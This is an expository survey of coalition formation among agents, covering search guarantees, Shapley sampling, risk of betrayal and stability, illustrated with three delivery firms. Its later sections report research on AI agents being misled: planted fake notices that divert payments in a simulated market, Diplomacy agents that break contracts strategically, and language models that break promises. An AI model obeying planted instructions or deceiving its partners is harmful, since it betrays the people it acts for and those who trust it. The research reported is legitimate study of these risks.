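*Anytime Coalition Structure Generation with Worst Case Guarantees* (Sandholm, Larson and colleagues, 1998) shows how many partitions of the agents into alliances an agent must examine before it can guarantee anything about the best one it has found. Their 1999 paper develops the same search, which sorts the partitions into levels by number of alliances.

| Level | Partitions of the three firms, with their totals |
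|---|---|
| 1 | ABC together (15) |
| 2 | AB and C (14); AC and B (12); BC and A (10) |
| 3 | A, B and C each alone (10) |

The search begins with levels 1 and 2 so that the agent sees every alliance at least once, since an unseen alliance could be worth any amount. The alliance of all agents appears at level 1. Every smaller alliance appears at level 2, where the agents it leaves out form the other alliance.

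A group of *a* agents has 2^*a* − 2 possible alliances smaller than the whole group. Each partition at level 2 consists of two of these alliances, so level 2 has 2^(*a*−1) − 1 partitions. Level 1 has one partition, so the two levels together have 2^(*a*−1), or four for three firms.

No smaller selection of partitions works. Suppose there are four firms and the agent skips the partition into AB and CD. It still has to see both pairs, but no other partition contains both, because the two pairs together include all four firms. The agent therefore needs two partitions to replace the one it skipped, such as AB with C and D each alone, and CD with A and B each alone. Sandholm and colleagues prove that an agent that skips r partitions at level 2 needs at least r + 1 others to make up for them.

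If no alliance has a negative value, the best partition found after searching these two levels may be worth as little as 1/a of the optimum, but no less. The optimal partition contains at most a alliances, each worth no more than the most valuable alliance, so its total value is at most a times the value of that alliance. The agent has already seen a partition containing the most valuable alliance, and that partition is worth at least as much as the alliance itself.

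In the worst case, ten agents are each worth 1 alone and every larger alliance is worth 0. The best partition leaves everyone alone and is worth 10. Level 1, which puts all ten agents in one alliance, has a total of 0. Level 2, which splits them into two alliances, reaches at most 1, when one agent stands apart from the other nine. After searching both levels, the agent has examined 512 of the 115,975 partitions, and the best one it has found is worth a tenth of the optimum.

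Sandholm and colleagues then jump to the top level, where everyone is alone, and work downwards. That single extra partition halves the factor. It removes the worst case above, and the new one has ten agents who are worth 1 in each of five particular pairs and nothing otherwise. The search has not yet seen two of those pairs in the same partition, so it finds 1 where 5 is possible. Their formula gives these guarantees for ten agents:

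| Partitions examined | The optimum is at most |
|---|---|
| fewer than 512 | no limit |
| 512 | 10 times the best found |
| 513 | 5 times |
| 1,308 | 3 times |
| 30,015 | 2 times |
| 115,975 | equal to the best found |

The order of the search determines how soon an agent has a guarantee on the quality of its solution. An agent that started with every agent alone and merged alliances step by step would have no guarantee until it reached the last partition, because only that one contains the alliance of everyone.

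With 20 agents, the first guarantee requires searching 524,288 partitions, about one in every hundred million. The number doubles with each additional agent, reaching about 550 billion with 40 agents. The theorem also implies that a method that searches fewer partitions, such as one that caps alliance size, can't give a guarantee that holds for all possible alliance values.

A guarantee of at least a tenth of the optimum is also weak, but it describes the worst case. Sandholm and colleagues report a later experiment that compared three search orders under four ways of generating alliance values. Their search order performed close to the best of the three in every setting.

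### What later algorithms improved

Viet Dung Dang and Nicholas Jennings reached the same guarantees with much less search. According to Rahwan and Jennings, Dang and Jennings examined selected partitions at each remaining level instead of searching each level completely before starting the next.

Sorting partitions by the sizes of their alliances was a larger change. It puts the 115,975 partitions of ten agents into only 42 groups. *Faster Optimal Coalition Structure Generation via Offline Coalition Selection and Graph-Based Search* (Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues, 2024) describes how the IP algorithm, published by Talal Rahwan and colleagues in 2009, combines this sorting with branch and bound, which discards any part of the search that can't beat the best answer so far.

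The partitions of the three firms fall into three groups: all three together, a pair and a single, and three singles. The best pair is worth 12 and the best single firm 4, so a pair and a single can be worth at most 16, and three singles at most 3 × 4 = 12. Once the agent has found that ABC is worth 15, it can discard the three singles without adding up their values. It must still check the partitions into a pair and a single, since 16 is more than 15. The best of these is worth 14, which proves that 15 is optimal.

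The fastest exact methods now combine this idea with dynamic programming. SMART, an algorithm by Taguelmimt and colleagues, saves time by computing the best split only for alliances of certain sizes. For ten agents, one process does this for alliances of 2, 4, 6 or 10 members, and another does it for alliances of 2, 8 or 10. Together they cover all 42 possible combinations of alliance sizes. In the paper's experiments, SMART found optimal partitions faster than the two quickest earlier algorithms, ODP-IP and BOSS, for every distribution of values tested. *A Multiagent Path Search Algorithm for Large-Scale Coalition Structure Generation* (Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues, 2025) uses path search for problems with many agents.

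These exact methods still need the value of every alliance as input. Rahwan and Jennings divide the work of computing those values among the agents. Each agent uses its own number to work out which alliances to value, so the agents exchange no messages and never value the same alliance twice. With 25 agents, Shehory and Kraus's earlier method of sharing the work led to about 383 million redundant calculations. However, Rahwan and Jennings assume that everyone reports honestly, and competing delivery firms might not do so.

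*Near-Optimal Coalition Structures in Polynomial Time* drops the worst-case guarantee and assumes that alliance values follow a simple random model. Under that assumption, approximate methods from statistics come close to the optimum with high probability, in time that grows only as a fixed power of the number of agents. This is consistent with Sandholm and colleagues' theorem, which allows any values. But A has to judge whether its own market resembles the random model, and a market with a contract that pays only if everyone joins probably doesn't.

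### Using what is known about the tasks

A can sometimes rule out an alliance without calculating its value. If B and C serve districts with no roads or depots in common, they gain nothing by pairing, and A can leave BC off the list at no loss. A has to apply this rule narrowly, because if it dropped every alliance that contains both B and C, it would also drop ABC and end up with 14 instead of 15.

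In *Coalition Formation*, Aknine and Shehory tested this kind of pruning together with a concession-based negotiation method that builds on work by Kraus, Shehory and Gilad Tasse. Their agents analysed web documents for racist content. Each agent applied one linguistic criterion, such as the frequency of certain word pairs, and had to agree with the others on who would analyse what. The agents grouped each task with any tasks whose results it needed, and never put two tasks in the same plan if they measured the same thing by different methods.

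Each agent first proposed the partitions it most preferred, then gradually moved to less attractive ones, but never to one that would leave it worse off than having no new agreement. With ten agents and ten documents, the agents evaluated 8,983 partitions and sent 5,058 to one another. Aknine and Shehory calculated that the agents would have had 45,927 partitions to consider without the information about dependencies, so they examined about a fifth of that number.

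Aknine and Shehory also report that gains were about 13% higher on average when agents used the dependencies. They attribute this to saved computation, so it is not evidence that the agents found better alliances. Each result is an average of ten tests in one application. They warn that the computation required rose steeply with the number of agents and that larger systems may be difficult to handle. The experiment shows that pruning saves computation, but it does not measure how often pruning discards a good alliance.

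### Taking the first adequate offer

A satisficing agent accepts the first offer that meets its threshold, so its shortlist contains only that offer. Language-model agents often stop at the first offer even when instructed to get the best deal.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025) studies this in a simulated market built at Microsoft. Agents acting for customers search for restaurants or building contractors, exchange messages with those businesses' agents, receive proposals and pay for one. A purchase has value only if it includes every item and amenity the customer asked for, and each customer agent has instructions to find the cheapest business that offers them all. The larger of the two markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses, and the researchers ran each experiment five times.

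Every model favoured the first proposal it received, accepting it in 60% to 100% of cases and almost never choosing the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always accepted the first proposal in some conditions. GPT-4.1 had the most balanced result when hiring contractors, choosing the first proposal in 60% of cases and the third in 13.3%. Bansal and colleagues report that answering first generally gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage.

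An option's position in a list mattered much less than its order of arrival. When the search results showed three identical businesses, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each about equally often. These models could compare options they saw together, but when options arrived one by one, they didn't wait for the later ones.

Taking the first proposal does harm only if a later one is better. The evidence of harm comes from another experiment, in which Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results from 3 to 100. An ideal agent would do no worse, since it could ignore the extra results, but customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that a longer list leads agents to contact more unsuitable businesses, whose proposals arrive early and are accepted, but they did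 not test this explanation separately. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which contacted them all, did no better.

A short list can work very well if it is carefully chosen. When agents received the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result.

*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices between hotels, showing all the options together and in both orders. Five models, all small, picked the first-listed hotel 88% to 100% of the time. The other 23 chose according to the hotels offered, which is consistent with the finding that stronger models can compare the options in a list.

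Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* tests bargaining with a single seller whose opening price is always above the buyer's limit. In 95% of tasks, GPT-4.1 neither gathered information nor argued for its user. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash negotiated with some care but still got a poor price in roughly 90% of tasks. Explicit instructions to push for the user raised GPT-5.4's score by only 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because there is only one seller, the benchmark can't show whether these models would compare partners if they had several.

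Training may help with that. In an example from *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), three buyers open with bids between $9.00 and $10.50. An untrained seller agent pursues the buyer who bid $10.50, whose budget is $25.40, and never discovers that another buyer has $40.11. After reinforcement learning, which rewards the agent for good results, the seller uses its first three turns to quote each buyer the list price of $34.99. In that run, the richest buyer raises its bid from $10.45 to $18.00, while the other two barely change theirs. Using three turns to explore is a small sacrifice here compared with the difference between the budgets.

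### How a partner can exploit a short list

If A's shortcut is predictable, other firms can exploit it. Suppose C knows that A will accept the first offer of at least 4.5. The pair AC is worth 8, so C can quickly offer exactly 4.5 and keep 3.5, which is more than its fallback of 2 and its Shapley share of 2.67. B earns 4 alone, and the three firms earn 12 in total. A could have earned 6 by splitting evenly with B.

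A higher threshold would have protected A. If A insisted on 6, C would have only 2 left after giving A its share, which is no more than C gets alone. B could still meet the threshold and keep 6 for itself. The threshold therefore determines who can gain by arriving first. A shouldn't reveal it, because a partner who knows the figure has no reason to offer more.

An early offer can influence the terms even when nobody accepts it immediately. In the simulated markets of *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), the first offer pulled later ones towards it, even the other side's opening offers, which could have started anywhere. In the supply-chain negotiations of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), though, final terms followed the opening offer much less closely when the seller made it than when the buyer did.

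A partner can also fill the list with its own offers. Suppose A has time to read three offers and picks them at random. If B and C send one each, A reads both. If C sends 19 variations of its offer and B still sends one, A has only a 15% chance of seeing B's. If A reads offers in order of arrival, C can keep B's from being read by sending three first. Customers' gains fell when Bansal and colleagues lengthened the search results, which suggests that irrelevant options can do damage even when nobody adds them on purpose.

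Another tactic is to get rivals excluded from consideration. Bansal and colleagues let some restaurants put false claims in their descriptions, including fake emergency notices that competitors were closed or under criminal investigation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune, but with GPT-4o and two smaller open models, planted instructions often diverted all payments to the dishonest business.

Whoever draws up the list can exercise the same power with less effort. Five models in Kireyev's study nearly always chose the hotel listed first, so a booking site could decide nearly all their purchases by changing the order of the hotels.

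A can remove much of the advantage of making an offer quickly by collecting offers until a fixed time and then comparing them together, if the offers stay open and the delay does little harm. It can limit each firm to one offer, though C may get around this by registering under several names. It can also reserve a place on the list for a partner chosen at random.

Problems can also arise with honest partners if many agents shorten their lists in the same way. In a freight-market simulation reported in *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), language-model agents all chose the same carrier on the first day because they shared the same preferences. Showing them more carriers raised the average concentration of business from 0.26 to 0.43. Telling them each carrier's remaining capacity lowered concentration by 0.15 and doubled the shippers' gains.

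## Estimating benefits and risks from a sample

Once firm A has a shortlist, it has to estimate how much it would gain from each alliance. In a large group, A can estimate its Shapley value by drawing joining orders at random, recording how much the total rises when A joins in each one, and averaging these increases. *A Study of Proxies for Shapley Allocations of Transport Costs* (Aziz, Cahan and colleagues, 2014) traces the use of this method, called Monte Carlo estimation, for Shapley values to a 1960 paper by Mann and Shapley.

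Three firms don't need to sample, since they can list all six orders, but their case shows how much single draws vary. A's added value ranges from 4 to 9, with a mean of 6.67 and a standard deviation of 2.13. It is only 4 in two of the six orders, so a single draw makes joining look no better than the fallback a third of the time.

The standard error, which is the typical error of the average, is 2.13 divided by the square root of the number of draws, so halving it takes four times as many draws. A needs more draws when the gap between the options is smaller. If A is comparing the average with its fallback of 4, three draws are enough to make the gap larger than two standard errors. If A could instead take 6 from an even split of the gain with B, the gap is only 0.67, and A needs about 41 draws. A would also lose less by getting that comparison wrong.

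Two standard errors is a rule of thumb that treats the average as normally distributed. Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, object that this holds exactly only as the number of draws goes to infinity, and that nobody can say how large the error is before then. They use Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any number of draws:

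number of draws ≥ r² × ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here r is the range of A's added value, ε is the error A will accept, and δ is the chance of a larger error. With a range of 5, an error of 0.5 and 95% confidence, A needs 185 draws, compared with about 70 under the normal approximation. With the extra draws, the guarantee holds for any distribution of values within the range, but A has to know the range beforehand.

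All the firms can use the same orders, since each order gives one added value for every firm. But they may not trust whoever draws the orders, because the draw can affect their shares. If the firms settled their shares with a single draw, A would get 9 by joining last and 4 by joining first. Conitzer and Sandholm describe a proposal in which every firm submits an encrypted order and the firms combine them. The result is random as long as at least one firm honestly chose its order at random. A firm could still cheat if it could change its decryption key after seeing the others' orders.

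### Getting more from each draw

A can replace the 41 independent draws with far fewer, carefully chosen ones. Maleki and colleagues propose stratified sampling, which divides the cases into similar groups and samples each one. Suppose A groups the orders by its own position. It always adds 4 when it joins first and 9 when it joins last, and when it joins in the middle, it adds either 6 or 8. One draw from each position gives an estimate of either 6.33 or 7, so three draws are enough to show that joining is worth more than 6.

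Another method pairs each order with its reverse. If A joins early in one, it joins late in the other, so much of the variation cancels. The three possible pairs average 6.5, 6.5 and 7, so a single pair is enough.

Paired sampling applies the same idea to alliances, valuing each one together with the group it leaves out. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) explains that this works because the shares depend only on the differences between the two values. Li, Yu and Low (2026) show in *Adalina* that pairing reliably helps when no alliance has a negative value, but can increase the error when some alliances gain and others lose.

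A riskier way to save work is to abandon an order partway through. Ghorbani and Zou's *Data Shapley* (2019), which values the training data of machine-learning models, stops once the group's value is close to the total and credits everyone still to join with zero. In their experiments, this saved a lot of computation and caused little bias, because a model that already has plenty of data gains little from more. The bias may be larger for delivery firms. If the three firms stop whenever the value is within 3 of the total, they stop each time A and B join before C, and C loses credit for the 3 it would have added. C's estimated share falls from 2.67 to 1.67, which is less than the 2 it earns alone, so C would wrongly stay out.

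*Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) describes a version of the calculation that stops as soon as one member adds less than a threshold, and gives that threshold as the limit on the bias. That limit holds only if later members also add little. Under the contract that pays 15 only when all three firms take part, the first firm to join adds nothing, so the calculation stops and estimates each firm's share as 0 when the true share is 5.

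### Guarantees for larger groups

Sampling matters more as the group grows. To compare the guarantees, suppose every alliance is worth between 0 and some maximum, and the agents want 95% confidence that the total error is at most a tenth of that maximum. The total error is the square root of the sum of the squared errors in all the shares. The sampling columns use formulas from Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, and from *Adalina*.

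| Agents | Alliances in the full table | Values needed, Jia and colleagues | Values needed, Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 535,000 | about 182,000 |
| 30 | about 1.07 billion | about 1.28 million | about 301,000 |

Jia and colleagues draw joining orders, and each order requires one alliance value per agent. Li and colleagues draw alliances instead. Each alliance's value raises its members' estimates and lowers everyone else's, so a single value improves every estimate. The number of values they need grows in proportion to the number of agents, as long as the maximum stays fixed.

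With 20 agents, reducing the guaranteed total error from 10% to 4% of the maximum would take about 1.14 million values, more than the full table contains. But a 10% error is fairly large. If 20 firms share the maximum, the average share is 5% of it, and a total error of 10%, spread evenly, puts each share off by about 2.2% of the maximum. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (2026) makes the general point that an agent's share shrinks as the group grows, roughly as log n / n in its setting, so an estimate is useful only if its error shrinks faster.

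These formulas cover the worst case, and practical methods can do better. Adalina, the algorithm in Li and colleagues' paper, subtracts the running average from each value it draws. This helps because adding the same amount to every alliance's value makes the estimate noisier without changing anyone's share. Li and colleagues tested Adalina on twelve problems with 32 to 3,072 players where they could compute the exact answer. It consistently performed well on related measures, but an existing method, unbiased kernelSHAP, was sometimes significantly better at estimating the Shapley value.

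Some large groups don't need sampling. Conitzer and Sandholm show that if an alliance's value is a sum over separate issues, an agent can compute its exact Shapley value for each issue and add the results. If 20 firms work in 30 districts, and only three firms matter in each, the agent needs 240 table entries, eight per district.

### When each value is itself hard to compute

Sampling reduces the number of alliances an agent has to value, but valuing each one may still require planning a delivery route. *Fair Division by Contribution* (2026) proves that a manageable number of samples can bring the estimate within any chosen percentage of the true Shapley value, assuming an agent can compute each alliance's value quickly. Aziz and colleagues study a delivery problem where that assumption fails. They divide the length of one truck's tour among the shops it visits, and prove that even approximating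 the right share within a constant factor is NP-hard.

Sampling errors are smaller on ordinary maps than in the worst case. On 50 random maps with ten shops each, 100 draws gave an average error of about 10% per shop and a maximum of about 20%. But every draw required finding the best tour for each successive group of shops, and Aziz and colleagues found exact shares impractical to compute beyond about 15 shops.

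They therefore tested six substitutes that need little computation, and three gave good approximations. The simplest divides the cost among the shops in proportion to their distance from the depot, but it can be badly wrong. Suppose nine shops stand together on one side of the depot and a tenth stands equally far away on the other side. The tenth shop accounts for half the driving, but it would pay only a tenth of the cost.

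Agents can also learn to bargain without calculating the value of every alliance. In *Coalitional Bargaining via Reinforcement Learning*, Mak, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained agents representing delivery companies to do this, so that they needed to solve the routing problem only once. The agents found the best alliance 79% of the time and ended up 4.2% below the optimum on average, and the method cut the running time by 62%.

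Most of this work also treats the alliance values as fixed, as *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026) notes of existing estimators, so A cannot predict next month's orders by drawing more samples. An accurate estimate also doesn't establish whether the partners will stay, because it only puts the division within some distance of the core, as Tran, Ta and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning the Expected Core of Strictly Convex Stochastic Cooperative Games*.

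### Risks that a sample misses

A's added value always stayed between 4 and 9, so an estimate from any single draw could not be far off. Outcomes can vary much more when a partner might betray A. Suppose A gains 2 from an alliance in 99% of cases, but loses 300 in the other 1% because a partner takes its customers. The expected value is 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 300 = −1.02, so A should refuse.

If A simulates this alliance 100 times, there is a 37% chance that no run contains a betrayal. In that case every run shows a gain of exactly 2, so the estimated standard error is zero and A's estimate looks exact even though it leaves out the risk of betrayal.

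A hundred runs without a betrayal are consistent with a betrayal rate of up to about 3%, but the alliance stops being worthwhile at 2/302, or about 0.66%. A would need about 450 such runs in a row to be 95% confident that the rate is below that. Under Hoeffding's bound, the number of draws required grows with the square of the range, so increasing the range from 5 to 302 raises the number needed for an error of 0.5 from 185 to about 673,000.

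A can look for the rare loss with a stress case, in which it assumes that the partner has defected and simulates what follows. A single run is enough to find the loss of 300, so this takes very little computation. But someone has to think of the case, and the result doesn't show how likely the partner is to defect. A can still use the loss to work out that it should join only if it believes the partner would defect less than once in 151 times.

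Importance sampling produces the rare event more often than it really occurs, then gives it less weight in the average. Suppose A simulates betrayal in half its runs when the true rate is 1%. It multiplies each loss by 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, which turns −300 into −6, and each gain by 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, which turns 2 into 3.96. The average of −6 and 3.96 is −1.02, which is the true expected value. A needs about 95 runs to separate this average from zero by two standard errors, compared with about 3,500 under ordinary sampling.

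However, A must know the true betrayal rate to set the weights. If betrayal really happens 0.5% of the time, the alliance is worth 0.49, but A still calculates −1.02 and refuses a good deal. The method suits risks that build up from causes with known frequencies, such as a partner running out of cash after several bad months. It is much less useful when the only evidence about a partner is that it has not cheated yet.

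A can also set a worst-case limit and reject any alliance in which it could lose more than, say, 50. A then doesn't need to estimate probabilities, but it will reject some good alliances. For example, at a betrayal rate of 0.1%, the same deal would be worth 1.70, and A would still refuse it.

Changing the deal may be better than refusing it. Suppose A keeps most of its vans until the partner has done its share, which reduces the gain to 1.5 and the possible loss to 30. At the original rate of 1%, the alliance is now worth 1.19. *Agent Madoff* (Tan, 2019) describes a similar limit in Diplominator, an earlier program for the board game Diplomacy, which at some point stopped helping another player until that player had helped it in return.

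The harm may also come from outside the alliance. Conitzer and Sandholm mention that when C's actions affect v(AB), it can be defined pessimistically by assuming that C does whatever hurts A and B most. This assumption protects A from surprises by C but not from a breach by B, and it undervalues the alliance if C is just busy with its own parcels.

### Agreements in Diplomacy

Researchers have used the board game Diplomacy to test such estimates since the 1980s. Seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. They negotiate before each turn, then reveal their moves simultaneously, and they don't have to keep their promises. There are between 10^21 and 10^64 legal actions per turn, so no player can work out the exact value of an agreement.

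Tan's Agent Madoff, built for a 2017 competition, scored provinces with a fixed formula. Each important province started with 10 points and every other province with 1, and each gained 0.3 times the points of its neighbours. The agent also kept a score for each player, adding 5 for support and subtracting 10 for an attack. It did not need to estimate the risk of betrayal, because the competition's software enforced every promise.

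In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) estimated the value of agreements by simulation. They gave agents that DeepMind had trained to play without communicating two protocols for making contracts about the next turn. In the Mutual Proposal protocol, a contract not to attack each other took effect if both players proposed it. In the Propose-Choose protocol, players offered contracts that specified every move by both sides. Each player then chose one contract, which took effect only if the partner chose it too.

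To value a peace contract, an agent sampled possible moves by all seven players, and a trained network estimated each player's chance of winning from the resulting positions. The agent then repeated the estimate with the contract in place, redrawing only the moves that would break the peace. It proposed peace if its own average chance of winning was higher with the contract. Reusing the other moves reduced the noise in the comparison. A could do the same by testing two alliances on the same simulated week of orders.

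The agent also had to search for detailed contracts. It sampled many moves for each side, kept the most promising, and considered every combination. It scored each combination by multiplying the two players' gains over what they could expect without the deal. A and B would divide their 12 equally under this rule, which game theorists call the Nash bargaining solution. Each would gain 2 over its fallback of 4, for a product of 4, whereas a split of 7 and 5 would give 3 × 1 = 3. Since either player might sign with someone else, the agent also simulated the other negotiations and adjusted the fallbacks.

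When contracts were binding, negotiating agents won more often than silent ones. Over 10,000 games for each mix of players, they won up to 2.49 times as often with detailed contracts and up to 1.56 times as often with peace contracts.

### What happened when agents broke their word

Kramár and colleagues then let some agents break contracts. One type, the Conditional Deviator, assumed that its partner would comply and looked for the most profitable reply, even if that broke the contract. It won two to three times as often as the honest negotiators.

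Larger samples would not have protected the honest agents, because when they valued a contract, they sampled the partner's moves only from those the contract allowed. Betrayal therefore had a probability of zero in every simulation. A would make the same mistake if it simulated a thousand weeks of deliveries with software in which B always carries A's parcels. Before deciding how many simulations to run, A should check whether the loss it fears can occur in them. Running a copy of the partner's own program would be a more ambitious remedy, but it has its own problems.

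As a defence, Kramár and colleagues had agents respond to breaches after they happened. Some agents refused all further contracts with a player that had cheated them, which reduced or removed the cheat's advantage. Sanctioning agents also chose moves that both lowered the cheat's chance of winning and raised their own. When sanctioning agents outnumbered the cheats, they won much more often than the cheats did.

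Kramár and colleagues next tuned a deviator to play against six sanctioning agents. This Learned Deviator kept its contracts until a breach would bring a large immediate gain and the victims were too weak to retaliate effectively. With peace contracts, it honoured 99.8% of its agreements and won only 1.7% more often than the sanctioning agents. In games where it cheated, it first did so at turn 82 on average, and those games lasted 101 turns. It won 53.1% of these games, although part of that success must come from the strong positions in which it chose to cheat.

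The Learned Deviator is a real example of a risk that samples miss. If its breaches had been spread at random, a sample of 100 of its contracts would have contained none 82% of the time. But it saved them for the moment when they would benefit it, so its early record was even less informative. An agent estimating this risk should simulate the situations in which its partner would gain most from cheating, instead of averaging over ordinary turns.

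An agent that punishes a cheat also gives up some of its own chance of winning, and it gives up more when many players cheat. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of sanctioning agents was close to an equilibrium but not at one, because an agent could gain by ceasing to punish. Their agents also saw every breach on the next turn, whereas a delivery firm may take months to notice that its parcels always go out last.

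More recent work deals with promises made in ordinary language. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) flags proposals that are likely to be deceptive, using the reward model from Cicero, a 2022 agent that played Diplomacy at a competitive human level. The reward model estimates how good an outcome is for a player. This moves the check to before the agreement, when A can still refuse.

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) measured how often language models playing France broke their promises, using another model to identify those promises. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest rate and Kimi K2 the highest, with no clear relationship to model size. Models most often broke promises of support or joint attack. The count included indirect violations and failures to act, so it is not comparable with the Learned Deviator's 99.8%. Each model's rate also comes from only eight games, and a partner that cheats in one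 game out of a hundred has a 92% chance of not cheating in any of eight. A model's record may also no longer predict its behavior when its instructions change. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) cites earlier work in which new prompts alone turned cooperative models adversarial.

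## Judging whether an alliance will hold when members misjudge its value

An alliance can benefit all its members and still break up because some of them misjudge what they could earn elsewhere. Under their Shapley shares, firms A and B together receive 12.33 of the 15. They would earn 12 as a pair, so they should stay. If they misjudge v(AB) as 13, they expect to gain 0.67 by leaving C. They leave and earn only 12, which is 0.33 less than their shares. C falls from 2.67 to its fallback of 2, and the total drops from 15 to 14.

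A smaller mistake would have had the same effect. Any overestimate of v(AB) by more than 0.33, or about 3%, makes leaving look profitable. Errors about the other groups have to be larger before they matter:

| Group | Receives | Could earn alone | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.67 | 4 | 2.67 |
| B | 5.67 | 4 | 1.67 |
| C | 2.67 | 2 | 0.67 |
| A and B | 12.33 | 12 | 0.33 |
| A and C | 9.33 | 8 | 1.33 |
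| B and C | 8.33 | 6 | 2.33 |

If the firms have time to improve only one estimate, they should improve v(AB), because it has the smallest margin. They could also change the division. If C gives up 0.17 and A and B share it, the payments are 6.75, 5.75 and 2.5, and every group has a margin of at least 0.5. No division can raise the smallest margin above 0.5, because C's margin and the pair's margin always add up to 1, the amount by which the full alliance is worth more than the pair and C working separately. An alliance that is only slightly better than the next best partition can therefore survive only small errors, however its members divide the money.

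### Stability within a tolerance

Approximate stability relaxes the core by allowing a group to gain up to a set amount, ε, from leaving, so every group S must receive at least v(S) − ε. In *Probably approximately correct stability of allocations in uncertain coalitional games*, Pantazis, Fele and colleagues (2023) use a version in which each agent has its own tolerance.

The tolerance ε makes most sense as the cost of leaving. If A and B would have to spend 0.7 on breaking a depot lease and repainting their vans, they would stay even if they believed v(AB) to be 13. But a cost of leaving stabilizes bad divisions as well as good ones. If ε is 2, the equal split of 5 each counts as approximately stable, even though A and B could earn 2 more as a pair. If leaving is actually free, they would still gain by doing so.

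Approximate stability is also useful when the core is empty. Suppose again that every pair of firms is worth 12 and all three are worth 15. An equal split gives each pair 10, so no group could gain more than 2 by leaving, and an exit fee of 2 would hold the alliance together.

If every estimate is within 0.5 of the true value, a division that looks stable on the estimates is truly stable to within a tolerance of 0.5. The firms can be sure that a truly stable division will also look stable to them only if every group's margin is at least 0.5.

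### Stability against most groups

These checks still need a value for every group. Balcan, Procaccia and Zick (2015), in *Learning Cooperative Games*, check only a sample of groups. They call a division probably stable if a group drawn at random from some distribution is unlikely to gain by leaving. In their definition ε is a probability, so ε = 0.01 means at most 1% of draws produce a group that would gain.

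Their method takes a random sample of groups with their values and finds the smallest total payment that gives each sampled group at least what it could earn. This is a linear program, an optimisation problem that computers can solve quickly. With enough samples, the payments are probably stable with high confidence. Their total is never more than full stability would require, since they have to satisfy only some of the same conditions. The payments therefore fit within the value of the full alliance if the core isn't empty. If it is empty, they may exceed that value, but by no more than the smallest subsidy that would make the alliance stable, which is 3 when every pair is worth 12.

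*A Learning Framework for Distribution-Based Game-Theoretic Solution Concepts* (Jha and Zick, 2019) shows that the number of samples needed to find a good division grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents. Learning the values of all the groups can take an exponential number of samples, but a division for 20 firms consists of only 20 numbers, and a small sample is enough to rule out most of the bad divisions.

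The method can miss an alliance that would gain by leaving, as the three delivery firms show. Suppose the sample contains each single firm and the pairs AC and BC, but not AB. Paying each firm 4 satisfies all five conditions at the lowest possible total, 12. If the firms then share the remaining 3 equally, each gets 5, which is the equal split again. AB is the only one of the seven possible alliances that would gain by leaving.

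With 20 firms, a division that is stable against 99% of groups could still give about 10,000 groups a reason to leave. The distribution from which groups are drawn also matters, because two firms can probably organise an exit more easily than ten. Only 190 of the 1,048,575 possible groups are pairs, so a division could give every pair a reason to leave and still be stable against 99.98% of groups drawn uniformly. A uniform sample of 10,000 groups would have about a 1% chance of including any particular pair.

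Balcan and colleagues suggest sampling from the alliances that have actually formed, on the assumption that agents will keep forming similar ones. They note that if every observed alliance had at most two members, the result would probably be stable against pairs. It would offer no such protection against a group of three. Groups also leave when they have found a way to gain, so they aren't a random selection. A firm can reduce this risk by valuing each firm alone and every pair, which takes only 210 values for 20 firms, and sampling only the larger groups.

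The method also treats the sampled values as correct. If someone values AB at 13, the linear program will require that A and B together get at least 13. Sampling deals with values that nobody has computed, but the firms still need a margin or a tolerance for errors in the values they have computed.

Jha and Zick extend the approach to games in which agents care about which group they join and don't negotiate over money. The number of samples needed again grows in proportion to the number of agents, but finding an answer can be harder. When agents divide money, anyone can check a sampled group by adding up its members' payments. To check a partition of the agents into groups, an agent has to compare the sampled group with the group it is in, which may not be in the sample. Two games can therefore have the same values for every sampled group and still have different stable partitions.

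### Language models choosing their own teams

An agent's judgment can also vary from one occasion to the next. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, model this unreliability in language models that sort themselves into teams. An agent reliably prefers one team to another only if its share would be higher by more than a threshold, ε. Otherwise, it may choose either. If A and B had a threshold of 0.5, for example, they might choose a share of 12 over one of 12.33.

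Guo and colleagues use Nash stability, which means that no single agent would rather move to another team or work alone. It doesn't cover agents who leave together, so it would not detect the danger from A and B as a pair. It can also be impossible to achieve. In one of their examples, a strong agent earns 0.85 alone, a weak one earns 0.25 alone, and each would get 0.316 if they teamed up. The weak agent wants to join whenever they are apart, but the strong one then wants to leave, so neither arrangement is stable even if both judge perfectly.

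One theorem guarantees that a Nash-stable partition exists, and that agents can find it, if ε is less than half the smallest difference between an agent's possible shares and some other conditions hold. That difference is estimated at about 0.08, so ε would have to be below 0.04 for this guarantee to apply. The estimates of ε were far higher, at 0.14 for Claude 3, 0.15 for GPT-4 and 0.22 for Llama 3.

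They therefore give a lower limit on the probability of stability instead. With six agents, they count about 15 decisions, of which five are close. An agent gives the same answer again 86% of the time on a close decision and 98% of the time on a clear one. When all the answers were consistent, about 90% of episodes ended in a stable partition. If the decisions are independent, the limit is

0.86^5 × 0.98^10 × 0.90 ≈ 0.35

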